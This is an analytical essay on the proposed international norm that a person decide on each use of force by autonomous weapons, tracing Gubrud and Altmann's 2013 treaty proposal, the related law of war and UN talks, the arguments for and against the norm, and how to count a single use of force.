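# Requiring a human decision for each use of force: the norm, its verification and its enforcement

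## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

The human decision requirement is a proposed rule of international law under which an accountable person must decide on each use of violent force. It took this form in May 2013 in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper by the physicists Mark Gubrud of Princeton University and Jürgen Altmann of the Technical University of Dortmund. The paper is about how states could enforce a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) called for a universal norm "demanding a human decision for each single use of violent force", along with measures to verify human control and enforce accountability in each instance.

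The proposal requires that a person decide on each use of force, that someone else be able to check afterwards that a person did, and that a person answer for the decision if it was wrong. Without the check, a state could let software run its drones and say that an officer had given the order. Accountability is needed so that an officer who gives a wrong order faces consequences.

The treaty clause that would implement the norm covers both lethal and nonlethal force against any target, so a robot firing on another robot would need a human decision too. The clause applies only to robotic weapons, which makes it narrower than the norm, but a soldier with a rifle meets the requirement simply by pulling the trigger. Gubrud and Altmann also allowed a strictly limited exception for defences against incoming missiles and shells, where people react too slowly.

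### From Sheffield to the 2013 paper

The idea came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which Altmann founded at Sheffield in September 2009 with the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called only for an international discussion and suggested five topics. One was a ban on armed autonomous systems, and the statement added that machines "should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

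An expert workshop in Berlin went further a year later. The Berlin Statement declared it unacceptable for machines to control, determine or decide upon the application of force, and it held that at least one human being must be personally responsible and legally accountable for every such decision. A note to the text listed the decisions it covered as those to kill a person, to injure or incapacitate one, to start combat between military units, and to start a war. The statement allowed for exceptions where automation has long been customary or where human life faces an immediate threat. It rejected in advance the claim that robots must be free to fire on their own to survive and win.

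A majority of the participants voted for this text. Others disagreed with the wording or with the underlying ethics and politics, and some could not vote because of the institutions they worked for. Twenty-one people signed it. ICRAC dates the endorsement to October 2010, but *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010), a post on the blog Moral Machines, had already quoted the text on 25 September.

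Gubrud, who had presented the first version of the statement, explained the thinking behind it on 19 November 2012 in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (Gubrud, 2012), a personal essay that ICRAC did not endorse. He called the idea the "Principle of Human Control" and insisted that it was new, consistent with the laws of war but not derivable from them. He thought existing law allowed too much use of autonomous weapons. A commander who knows a weapon's limits can arguably take a calculated risk with it, as commanders do with soldiers, and a robot that recognises armed people on a roof might well do less harm than a 500-pound bomb dropped there. He reasoned that if poor discrimination were the only objection, the remedy would be to regulate the weapons and field them slowly until they improved, and he wanted a rule that would still apply after they had improved.

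The essay also defined the decision more narrowly. The Berlin list covered decisions ranging from a single killing to a war, but Gubrud now wanted at least one accountable person, and preferably exactly one, for each decision to use force "against a particular person or object at a particular time and place".

The 2013 paper added proposals for a treaty, an organisation to run it, and a recorder that would seal the data of each attack for later inspection. Sauer (2013) announced the paper on 31 May 2013 in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched* and described its technical part as a "first conceptual sketch", and Gubrud and Altmann made no stronger claim for it. The principle became ICRAC's official position. In its revised mission statement, ICRAC (2014) called for a binding treaty against autonomous weapons and opposed letting machines make the decision to kill or use violent force.

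### Who or what picks the target

An autonomous weapon works in a fixed sequence, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal. When the readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it did not choose that particular vehicle, and probably will not know in advance which one the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where.

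None of this needs artificial intelligence. A landmine fits the description, as do the rapid-fire guns that protect ships against missiles and certain loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and dive onto a target. The ICRC leaflet *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (August 2026) describes autonomous weapons as already a reality and spreading fast. They count as already a reality partly because the definition includes mines, which are old. The spread is newer, and it matters for a proposal that was meant, in 2013, to buy time before an arms race.

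With a remotely operated weapon, a distant person selects the target and gives the command to fire. FindLaw's *When Machines Kill*, a commentary on the Berlin workshop, gave the example of a drone strike in Pakistan, in which somebody at a monitor in Langley, Virginia, decides to launch the missile and sees the consequences on video. The Pentagon classes weapons between this and full autonomy as semi-autonomous. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), such a weapon may find, track and prioritise targets and time the shot, but it may engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. These definitions may change, since the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) announced a June 2026 order for an updated directive.

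"Automatic" is the least precise of the terms. Gubrud and Altmann used it for very simple devices, such as mines, proximity fuses and heat-seeking missiles, and suggested that a treaty could exclude these by listing them. They held that an autonomous weapon differs from an automatic one in degree, because it processes information in a more complex way. A mine is autonomous under the ICRC's definition, automatic under Gubrud and Altmann's, and outside the scope of the Pentagon's directive. Any count of the autonomous weapons now in service therefore depends on the definition used.

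A weapon with a person *in the loop* fires only when that person commands it, while a weapon with a person *on the loop* fires unless the person stops it. If the operator looks away for ten seconds, the first weapon will not fire, but the second may, because nobody stopped it. Gubrud and Altmann accept only weapons with a person in the loop, apart from the defensive exception.

A decision support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a person who then decides. The ICRC excludes such tools from its definition of autonomous weapons, but its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI warns that people may rely too heavily on their output. Gubrud and Altmann were stricter, requiring that a commander have enough information to judge an attack "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Read literally, that would rule out most uses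 of targeting software, and arguably even a digitally enhanced camera image.

Diplomats more often speak of "meaningful human control", the demand that a person's control over force be substantial and not merely formal. Human Rights Watch (2016) describes its purpose as ensuring that human perception and judgment inform the decision to use lethal force in a specific instance. Governments have proposed many variants, such as "appropriate levels of human judgement". In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) found that the proposals agree that people need some control over force in specific attacks, but differ on how and when they should exercise it. The human decision requirement gives one definite answer to the question of when, by requiring a person to decide on every use of force.

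### The law already in force

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its rules come up constantly in this debate.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. They may not target soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and they may target civilians only while those civilians are taking a direct part in the fighting.

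*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. No formula defines "excessive". Human Rights Watch notes that lawyers traditionally ask what a reasonable commander would have judged in the particular case.

*Precautions* in attack are the steps that planners and commanders must take beforehand. They must verify the target as far as is feasible, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

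The ICRC reads these rules as addressed to people. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgement. On this reading, the law already involves a human decision, because somebody always decides to launch the weapon. When activating it, that person must judge every strike it might make in the area and period in which it is active. Gubrud and Altmann would require more than this decision at activation. A person would also have to decide on each target, at a time when they can see what the weapon is about to hit.

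Governments have discussed such ideas mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty in force since 1983 that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiaries, through separate protocols. Talks on autonomy began there in 2014 and have been conducted since 2017 by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which affirmed eleven guiding principles in 2019. One is that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. This is much weaker than a rule about each use of force. The group's later mandate was to formulate "by consensus" the elements of an instrument, without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). Le Poidevin (2026) put the number of states in the talks at 128, and any one of them can block a text under the consensus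 rule. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

### Why the proposal governs conduct

Arms inspections work best for things that inspectors can see and count. Gubrud and Altmann pointed out that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would suit inspection well, because most such vehicles have no room for a crew and inspectors could recognize them at a glance. But under a treaty that permits remotely operated weapons and forbids autonomous ones, inspectors would have no visible difference to check, because the same aircraft may be able to operate either way.

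A semi-autonomous weapon may already be able to find, sort and rank targets, and conduct the attack once its operator gives the command. If it no longer has to wait for that command, it is autonomous. Gubrud and Altmann thought the conversion might be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch", and that a remotely operated drone with good sensors and a general-purpose computer might need only new software. To prove that no such option exists, an inspector would have to search all the code of a foreign military's weapons. Gubrud and Altmann judged this virtually impossible, and far too intrusive for states to accept. An investigator could, however, establish whether a person commanded a given attack.

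Weapons built since then bear them out. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company has marketed them with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must approve each engagement, which puts a person in the loop. Marketing and an interview are weak evidence of how soldiers use the drones, but they do show that the same machine can support both arrangements.

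A 2021 UN report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone being used against retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had attacked autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says that an operator is meant to carry out the drone's strikes. Taking the drone apart could show what it was able to do, but establishing who or what chose the targets that day would require a record, and nobody can produce one.

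The U.S. Department of Defense directive takes the same problem into account. It covers weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and it generally requires senior approval before anyone develops an autonomous version of an existing non-autonomous weapon. It classifies weapons partly by how the military intends to use them.

Violations of a rule about conduct come to light only after the attack, if at all, so Gubrud and Altmann also kept a ban on development and testing. They argued that militarily potent autonomous weapons would need trials under full autonomous control so extensive that a state could hardly hide them. This argument was more persuasive in 2013 than it is now, after several years of drone warfare. A state can test new software in combat, and an outside observer may be unable to tell whether a person was flying the drone.

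### What the treaty would require

Gubrud and Altmann proposed to put the norm into an Autonomous Weapons Convention. Its central obligations would bind each state to:

- renounce weapon systems capable of autonomous target selection and engagement, from development and testing through to transfer and use;
- let no machine under its jurisdiction select and attack targets autonomously;
- ensure that, for each use of force by a robotic weapon, a responsible and accountable person selects the target and decides to engage.

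Further duties would support these:

- Commanders hold fire when they lack the information to judge an attack lawful.
- Operators refuse any system that does not give them positive control over targets and fire.
- States keep a record of each engagement and produce it when there is evidence of illegal autonomous operation.
- States register their remotely operated weapons and admit inspectors.
- The parties set up a treaty implementing organisation to run safeguards, consultations and investigations.
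- National laws punish violations, and oblige soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in them and to report them.
- States declare the existing weapons they will destroy and the programmes they will end.
- States consult one another when doubts about compliance arise.

The first obligation is hard to reconcile with the rest. It forbids weapons *capable* of autonomous attack, but the supporting duties assume that states will go on using remotely operated and semi-autonomous weapons, many of which could gain that capability through a software change. The ban would outlaw much of what the other clauses regulate if it were read strictly, and would prohibit little if it were read leniently. Gubrud and Altmann left the definitions to negotiators and to later amendment, so the proposal depends mostly on the third obligation, the only one of the three that a state could show it had met for each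 attack.

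## Arguments for and against requiring a person to decide

Few people object to humans controlling weapons, but requiring a person to decide on every use of force is a much stronger demand. A government could keep general control of a weapon by testing it, limiting where and for how long it may attack, and keeping the means to switch it off, without anyone having to look at a particular target. Some arguments for the norm, even good ones, support only this general control.

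### Whether the norm needs a proof

Gubrud argued for a new principle because he thought existing law too permissive. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants falls on the "Parties to the conflict", which normally means states, and a state could say it meets this duty by sending its machines only against military targets and accepting a few mistakes. When commanders judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, they have little to guide them except earlier cases and the prospect of a later review. Programmers could store the earlier cases in a database, and people could review a machine's attacks as they review an officer's.

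Instead of offering a proof, Gubrud wrote that almost everyone who considered the idea of machines deciding to kill found it abhorrent, though he cited no survey. He hoped this repugnance would drive a campaign. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), calls the belief that machine killing is wrong in itself "an article of faith", which people either accept or do not.

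Other supporters have looked for the norm in existing law. In a 2013 United Nations report, Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, cited the philosopher Peter Asaro's view that the law of war implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force. Heyns also pointed to the Fourth Hague Convention, which requires that a person command any combatant, and to the Martens Clause, which appeals to humanity and public conscience to protect people in cases that no treaty covers. Neither establishes the norm. An officer who sends out a hundred autonomous drones still commands them, and an appeal to public conscience needs the evidence of public feeling that Gubrud did not supply. Gubrud was probably right that the norm is new, but that means a state can reject it without breaking any rule it has already accepted.

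### Dignity

Heyns asked whether autonomous weapons would be acceptable even if they obeyed the law of war and saved lives on average, and he treated this as the overriding question. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) contains a fuller version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Killing someone respects their dignity only if whoever decides on it understands what a human life is worth and takes that into account.
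2. A machine cannot understand this. It has no compassion, and it processes people as data.
3. When an autonomous weapon attacks, the machine determines who dies.
4. The attack therefore violates the victim's dignity, even if the victim is a lawful target and the machine makes no error.

Heller rejects the claim that the machine determines who dies, arguing that a weapon runs the targeting rules people gave it, so the people who wrote the rules and launched the weapon decided to kill. ICRAC co-founder Rob Sparrow argues in *Robots and respect* (2016) that autonomous targeting is unethical, but even he allows that one could think of a robot as a tool that one person uses to try to kill another person, whose identity is not yet determined.

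Heller also points to ways of killing that states have long accepted. The crew of a B-52 at 25,000 feet do not know who is beneath them. Many American drone strikes have been "signature strikes" on groups of men whose behaviour fitted a pattern but whose identities nobody knew.

Supporters reply that timing matters. Human Rights Watch argues that developers reduce people to data long before an attack, so nobody considers the individual either then or at the moment of killing. In a later book chapter, which Heller quotes, Heyns held that in each instance "a human being should decide afresh". A bomber crew does decide afresh, although it sees very little. This is a fair answer about who decides, but it does not resolve the objection about bombing. If dignity demands attention to the individual victim, then much bombing and shelling violates it too, yet the requirement would permit it because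 a person gave the order.

If the dignity argument succeeds, it supports requiring a human decision for every use of force, since nobody can consider a particular victim in advance. But it covers only attacks on people, because empty tanks and robots have no dignity. Human Rights Watch accordingly wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and asks for meaningful human control over other autonomous weapons. *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026) likewise frames the absolute rule around attacks on human beings. Gubrud extended his rule to property and machines for a different reason, that "violence commits us", presumably because an attack by one robot on another can still pull their owners into a war.

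### Responsibility accepted in advance

A commander who releases an autonomous weapon cannot foresee the circumstances of each attack it will make. Gubrud argued that nobody can take responsibility in advance for violence in circumstances they could not fully anticipate, so a commander who claims to do so offers "a mere pretense of responsibility". In his view, confining the weapon to a certain area or period would not solve this problem.

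Unlike a machine, a soldier can be held responsible for a wrong decision, so the comparison with soldiers, who may also misjudge what they see, does not fully answer him. Heller has better examples, in which no second person is involved. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range after a helicopter drops it on a sonar contact. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War fired a torpedo at any Soviet submarine whose sound it recognised. Soldiers who fire a barrage target an area without picking out anyone in it. According to Heller, states have used such weapons and tactics for decades without ethical objection.

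The main difference is the risk of attacking the wrong target. In the deep ocean, almost anything that sounds like a Soviet submarine is one, but a drone that searches a town for armed men may find a policeman or a farmer guarding his sheep. Gubrud's argument is therefore stronger in less predictable surroundings, and it supports strict control in the town and looser control at sea. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in ICRAC's own working paper series, favour something like this. They warn that a uniform rule may be inadequate, because milder control might be enough for certain defensive systems and some very limited environments. They also object to leaving a weapon unrestrained after launch, especially among civilians.

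Heyns's United Nations report went further towards general control. It listed assigning responsibility in advance as a possible condition for using autonomous weapons, along with recording devices and a compulsory review of the footage whenever someone died. Assigning responsibility in advance would not settle whether a court could convict the person named.

### Mercy and the power to stop

The Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford points out that the law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but generally does not require them to. A soldier may spare an enemy who poses no immediate danger, whereas an autonomous weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile. If such mercy is worth preserving, and only someone who can see the target can show it, then a person should decide on each use of force.

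Heller doubts that there is much mercy to preserve. He argues that most soldiers in a firefight simply want to survive, and that stress and anger do far more harm in combat than compassion does good. Human Rights Watch cites research by a retired US Army Ranger who found that most men resist killing so strongly that many will die before they overcome that resistance. Neither side shows how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill, and that figure is needed to judge how much mercy there is to preserve.

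Gubrud was more concerned with how wars end. He wrote that they end when people decide to stop, partly because they feel the burden of killing and the pain of their own losses. Machines feel neither, and he expected that nobody would program them to back down. Handing the fighting to machines would therefore weaken our ability to say "Enough".

But a government can order its robots home, and if they work properly they will obey more promptly than an angry army. Leaders can end a war without having approved every shot. At most, this argument supports general control, with political leaders in command and a reliable way to switch the weapons off.

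Another objection is that autonomous weapons might make leaders more willing to start wars and less willing to end them. In his United Nations report, Heyns argued that a state whose soldiers face no danger has less reason to treat war as a last resort. Even if each conflict killed fewer people, more frequent conflicts could raise the total. Heller considers this the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons and adds support for it. Experiments with two Western publics found that support for military action fell as the number of foreign civilian deaths rose, so a weapon that spared civilians would also make wars easier to start. He then answers that high-altitude bombing, drones and even sniper rifles have the same effect, and that a ban would send human soldiers to die in place of robots.

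A worse problem is that this argument, which Heller considers the best one against autonomous weapons, gives the human decision requirement hardly any support. The norm permits remotely operated drones, which also keep their operators out of danger.

### Arms races and accidental war

Gubrud also feared that when the autonomous weapons of rival states faced one another, a malfunction or a misread movement might start an exchange of fire that no government had chosen. Each side would build systems to monitor and react to the other's, but nobody could test how they behave together because the engineers would be working against each other. If a person has to approve each shot, someone has a chance to notice the mistake. Gubrud also expected an arms race, since states would want autonomous weapons to fight other autonomous weapons, and each step would make the race harder to reverse.

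People also blunder into wars, as Gubrud acknowledged, but they usually do so more slowly, which leaves time for the two sides to talk. Another objection is that restraint can invite attack. *Digital escalation potential*, a 2024 article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, argues that if an enemy mistakes military restraint for weakness, measures meant to promote peace will generally lead to escalation. That is a good reason not to adopt the norm alone, but a weaker objection to a treaty that binds both sides and lets each check the other.

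A treaty requiring a human decision for each use of force would be hardest to uphold for strategic weapons, where it would matter most. Gubrud and Altmann thought that autonomous weapons designed to attack major weapon systems, perhaps in swarms, could be so valuable that states might secretly prepare them. They judged their proposed checks sufficient for weapons aimed at personnel and nonstrategic targets, but expected that strategic weapons might need stronger checks.

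Unlike the dignity argument, the argument about accidental war also applies to fights between robots. It supports requiring a human decision before the first shot and before each escalation. It gives little support for requiring a separate decision on each shot in the middle of a battle, because those decisions do little to prevent a war that has already begun.

### Frightened soldiers and steady machines

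The humanitarian case against the norm is that requiring a human decision would lead to more civilian deaths. It comes mainly from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable". Robots might kill fewer civilians because they do not need to protect themselves. Heyns's United Nations report describes a soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a combatant and shoots immediately out of an instinct for survival. A robot could go closer and fire only if someone fired at it. Arkin (2016) argued in *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant* that there may be a moral imperative to use such weapons if they reduce civilian deaths, and he compared this to what Human Rights Watch had said about precision-guided munitions in cities.

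Arkin would confine autonomous weapons to specialised missions, such as clearing rooms or countering snipers, and to high-intensity wars between states. He also warns against deploying them hastily.

Heller concentrates on the failings of people, who in combat are tired, angry, rushed and biased. He accuses critics of comparing machines with an ideal soldier who does not exist. His evidence on machines is thinner. He cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer products, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people do. Recognising a jacket in a product photograph is much easier than recognising a muddy uniform through smoke, and a weapon that was wrong one time in twenty would be alarming. Heller argues that the technology is far more likely to improve than human judgement is, which seems reasonable, but he does not claim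 that autonomous weapons already match soldiers.

Russia goes further. In September 2026 its delegate told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the advantages of such weapons in reducing harm were already visible and that there was no convincing case for new restrictions, but gave no figures. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025), an advocacy group, maintains that the use of AI in recent conflicts has coincided with more casualties, particularly when combined with unguided munitions. This is only a correlation, and an army that uses software to find more targets and then drops unguided bombs on them will probably kill more civilians however accurate the software is. The correlation casts doubt on Russia's claim about present practice, but Arkin's claim is about what careful use could achieve.

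A better reply to Arkin is that his choice of comparison favors his argument. A remote operator is not in danger either, and can also send a robot forward, wait, and shoot second. Gubrud noted that a robot that compares well with a 500-pound bomb may compare less well with a remotely operated robot. Arkin's argument therefore counts against the norm only where adding a person to a good machine makes the results worse. This can happen because people sometimes trust machines too much or too little. It would happen more often if commanders had to judge targets without help from software, as Gubrud and Altmann wanted.

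The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, whom Heller quotes, imagine a case in which machines do better alone, with autonomous weapons cutting civilian deaths in a conflict from 10,000 to 1,000. They suggest that this might well override their moral objection to such weapons. Human Rights Watch says that its objection would stand even if the weapons made no errors. In the imagined war, that position would mean accepting 9,000 more civilian deaths.

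### Speed and jammed links

The military argument against the norm is that a remote operator is no use when an attack unfolds faster than people can react or an enemy jams the radio link to a drone. A side that waits for a human decision in these cases will lose to a side that does not, so armies will either suffer for obeying the norm or abandon it. Heller expects that speed and swarming will soon put combat beyond human control altogether.

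Gubrud and Altmann partly addressed this with an exception for defences against incoming missiles and shells. Such a system would have to protect a place or vehicle with people in it, operate under human supervision, and never attack people. If a person had time to react, it would have to hold fire until safety required an automatic response. Gubrud added that it should normally stay off until a warning comes. He also acknowledged that supervisors of such systems have often failed to stop mistaken engagements, with deadly results, so the strict limit on targets probably offers more protection than the supervisor.

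Jamming can cut the link between an operator and a drone before or after the operator chooses a target. Suppose an operator picks out a tank on a video feed and orders the attack, and the link fails in the last few seconds while the drone homes in on that tank. On a natural reading, the attack meets the requirement, because a person selected the target and gave the order. If the link fails before the operator has picked a target and the drone searches for one by itself, the attack breaks the rule. Gubrud and Altmann would have the commander hold fire in that situation. An army that did so would lose some attacks, perhaps many where jamming is heavy, and the norm includes nothing to offset that loss.

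The need for speed depends partly on what others build. *Digital escalation potential* observes that defences must outperform human abilities against swarms only because the swarms exist. A treaty that kept both sides from fielding swarms would reduce the need for speed, but would not help against an enemy who refused to join.

### Deciding before the battle

Heller would rather move the human decision earlier. He takes up the engineer M. L. Cummings's idea of "meaningful human certification", under which people choose a lawful target or class of targets beforehand and make sure that the weapon can attack it at least as well as soldiers could. He argues that people judge better when they have time and are not under fire, so they should make their judgements before the fighting starts.

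People who decide in advance cannot know whether a particular attack will be proportionate. That depends on who is nearby and on the target's value at that moment, which Heyns stressed in his United Nations report is constantly changing. Certifying that a weapon recognises tanks does not establish that no bus has stopped beside the tank it is about to attack.

*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), calls for human control over "individual attacks, not simply overall operations". Under that standard, certifying a weapon cannot replace human control of each attack, though one attack may still involve many shots. The norm does allow a state to certify a weapon and also have a person decide on each target.

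### The missile that calls off its own strike

If a bus pulls up near the target in the last second before a strike, the person who ordered it may be unable to react. Gubrud himself raised the case of a missile whose sensors pick up something in flight that nobody could have seen at launch. If the missile fails to recognise a proper target, or detects people close by, it destroys itself safely or turns towards open ground and disarms its warhead. Gubrud thought that even an imperfect ability to abort would be better than none. But he added that "the machine would in effect be deciding whether to kill", and he left this as a borderline case.

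Gubrud's wording could be taken to forbid a missile that can cancel a strike a person has ordered. In his essay, he calls it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine" or decide upon violent force, and he gives narrowing the options as an example of determining it. A missile that cancels a strike determines whether force is used. The treaty clause he later wrote with Altmann is clearer, because it requires a person's decision only where force is used. If the missile aborts harmlessly, no force is used, so no decision is required. If it carries on and explodes, a person has decided on that attack. Gubrud and Altmann also require enough control to make unintended engagements nearly impossible, but they set no such requirement for unintended failures to engage.

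It helps to separate two rules that are easy to confuse:

- *A duty to decide:* no attack may happen unless a person has decided on it.
- *A ban on machine vetoes:* once a person has decided on an attack, the machine must carry it out.

Requiring a person to decide on each use of force does not imply that software must be banned from vetoing an attack. A company that requires the director's signature on every cheque can also let the bank refuse a cheque. The reasons behind the norm do not support a ban either, since a missile that aborts over an empty field kills nobody and the law of war contains no general duty to fire. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose building such vetoes into weapons, which they call "minimally-just autonomy". Their software would prevent attacks on protected symbols and sites and on people signalling surrender. Galliott argues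 that fears about speculative AI have held back such improvements to existing weapons.

Permission for a missile to veto a strike needs limits, however. If a missile turns away from one target and strikes another, it has made a new attack that nobody decided on. Vetoes can also amount to a choice of target. If an officer orders strikes on every vehicle in a valley and relies on the missiles to reject everything except tanks, the missiles are in practice choosing the targets, even though the officer chose them all on paper. To prevent this, the officer must select each target first and be able to justify the attack without counting on the veto.

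Some existing weapons are close to this line. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single target and to destroy or deactivate itself if it fails. Gubrud found it hard to see any objection to making these weapons more discriminating, or any reason they were not already autonomous weapons.

A veto can also get people killed. If an interceptor does not fire because an airliner is near, the people below remain exposed to the incoming missile. An enemy who knows that a weapon will turn away from civilians has a reason to keep them close. A missile may also turn back from a target that the commander had lawfully judged to justify some risk to bystanders. These are reasons to let the commander switch the veto off before launch, as part of the decision that the commander must answer for.

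## What counts as one use of force

Gubrud and Altmann demanded a human decision for each use of violent force, but they did not say how to count uses. Until negotiators define what counts as one use, nobody can tell whether an army has obeyed the norm.

Suppose an officer gives one order and 40 drones take off. Within an hour they destroy 40 military vehicles: 18 in a column on a road, 12 parked at a farm and 10 waiting at a river crossing. Each drone carries one warhead and hits one vehicle. The number of human decisions the norm requires here depends on the unit:

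| Unit | What one decision covers | Decisions required |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | Everything the drones do after launch | 1 |
| Attack, as the law of war uses the word | One operation, possibly with several targets and weapons | 1 or 3 |
| Specific group of targets | A formation that people have identified | 3 |
| Single target | One vehicle | 40 |
| Single shot | One warhead, shell or bullet | 40, or 80 if each drone fired twice |

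### The mission and the attack

If one use of force means one mission, the officer's order to launch is enough to comply. The norm then forbids almost nothing, because somebody always launches an autonomous weapon. Commanders can shrink a mission by limiting what the weapon may attack, for how long and over what area, as Boulanin and colleagues recommend. An hour over one valley is certainly safer than a week over a province, but the officer would still make only one decision, without knowing which vehicles the drones would hit.

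One possible unit is the attack, which military lawyers already use. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...", but does not specify their size. According to the British organisation Article 36, which works for public scrutiny of weapons, most commentators think that a single attack can include several targets, several weapons and a series of applications of force. The 40 strikes could therefore be one attack if the officer's staff planned them together, or three if they planned each site separately. The Protocol limits this somewhat by forbidding bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single objective.

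How strikes are counted affects the judgement of proportionality. If all 40 strikes count as one attack, the officer can weigh the total military gain against the total civilian loss, and a strike at the farm that killed a family to destroy one truck may look acceptable as part of the total. A norm that counts by attack would also let planners merge their plans to reduce the number of decisions required.

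Existing law already covers individual targets in one respect, since Article 57 of the Protocol sets out a duty to verify them. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) argues that this duty applies to the actual person or object that the weapon engages. He divides verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and singling out the individual target. An officer who sends drones to look for enemy armoured vehicles may have done much of this before launch, but cannot have singled out vehicles that the drones have yet to find. Nor can the officer have finished judging proportionality, which depends on knowing what the target is.

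On Sari's reading, a single attack on 40 vehicles involves 40 verifications. He examines how operators and machines might divide this work, and does not conclude that a person must carry out every part of each verification. If he is right, the law of war comes closer to counting by target than the word "attack" suggests, but his argument does not establish that a human must decide on each use of force.

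### A group that someone has identified

Counting by group would cut the 40 decisions to three. The U.S. Department of Defense uses this unit when it allows a semi-autonomous weapon to engage "specific groups of targets" that an operator has selected. Gubrud and Altmann complained that the 2012 version of the directive did not explain what selecting a group involved. They asked whether an operator with only one group in view could just say "Go". In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gubrud (2015) also asked whether a person could specify a group by its type, location, allegiance or behaviour. If a type is enough, "enemy tanks" is a group, and one decision could cover every enemy tank in a country.

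Governments argued over the same phrase in 2026, when the GGE was finishing its description of lethal autonomous weapons. The draft excluded a system if the personnel behind the attack had determined the "specific group of targets" it would engage, but not if a person had only set its potential targets or their characteristics. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the 31 August debate, Bangladesh asked for "group of specific targets" instead, because it feared that the existing word order would let a machine pick individual targets from a broader category. Panama and Colombia supported the change, which the ICRC had also proposed, while Mexico wanted to delete the word "group".

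The chair declined, explaining that he had chosen the word order deliberately. In "group of specific targets", each member of the group would be an individual target, so the word "group" would add nothing. Under his wording, people can choose a formation without choosing each vehicle in it.

Shortly before the GGE adopted its report on 4 September, the chair stated for the record what a specific group means. According to a United Nations transcript, it is one that the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation that they have identified. A category or class of targets does not qualify if the system itself determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage. The chair then invited comments, and no delegation disputed this reading. It remains a spoken understanding about a working description, which only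 determines which weapons are covered and does not oblige anyone to make a decision.

The chair's reading would, however, give the group a definite meaning if it were applied to the norm. If officers had watched the column, the farm and the crossing on video and ordered strikes on those three formations, three decisions would cover all 40 strikes, and the drones could divide the vehicles among themselves. If the officers had instead told the drones to destroy any armoured vehicles in the valley, the drones might have destroyed the same 40 vehicles, but nobody would have made a decision that counted under the norm.

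This unit is weak because groups change. A civilian lorry may join the column after the officers have looked at the column, and a drone ordered to attack the column may then hit the lorry. Ireland's delegate warned in the August debate that an operator's assessment of a target or group degrades the longer the system operates and the further it travels. Some delegations also worried about weapons that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets, and the chair responded by proposing that personnel also determine the moment of engagement.

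Using the GGE's paragraph to judge conduct raises another difficulty. The chair said that the paragraph's description depends on what a system is capable of, but the exclusion for specific groups depends on what officers did before a given attack. On that reading, the same 40 drones could fall outside the description one day, when officers have picked out a column, and inside it the next, when they have not.

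### A particular object, time and place

Gubrud's own unit is a particular person or object at a particular time and place, which gives 40 decisions in the example. The treaty clause he wrote with Altmann also suggests counting by single targets, since it requires a person to select "the target" for each use of force. Elsewhere in their paper, though, they imagine an operator choosing between "target groups", so they do not use the single target as the unit throughout.

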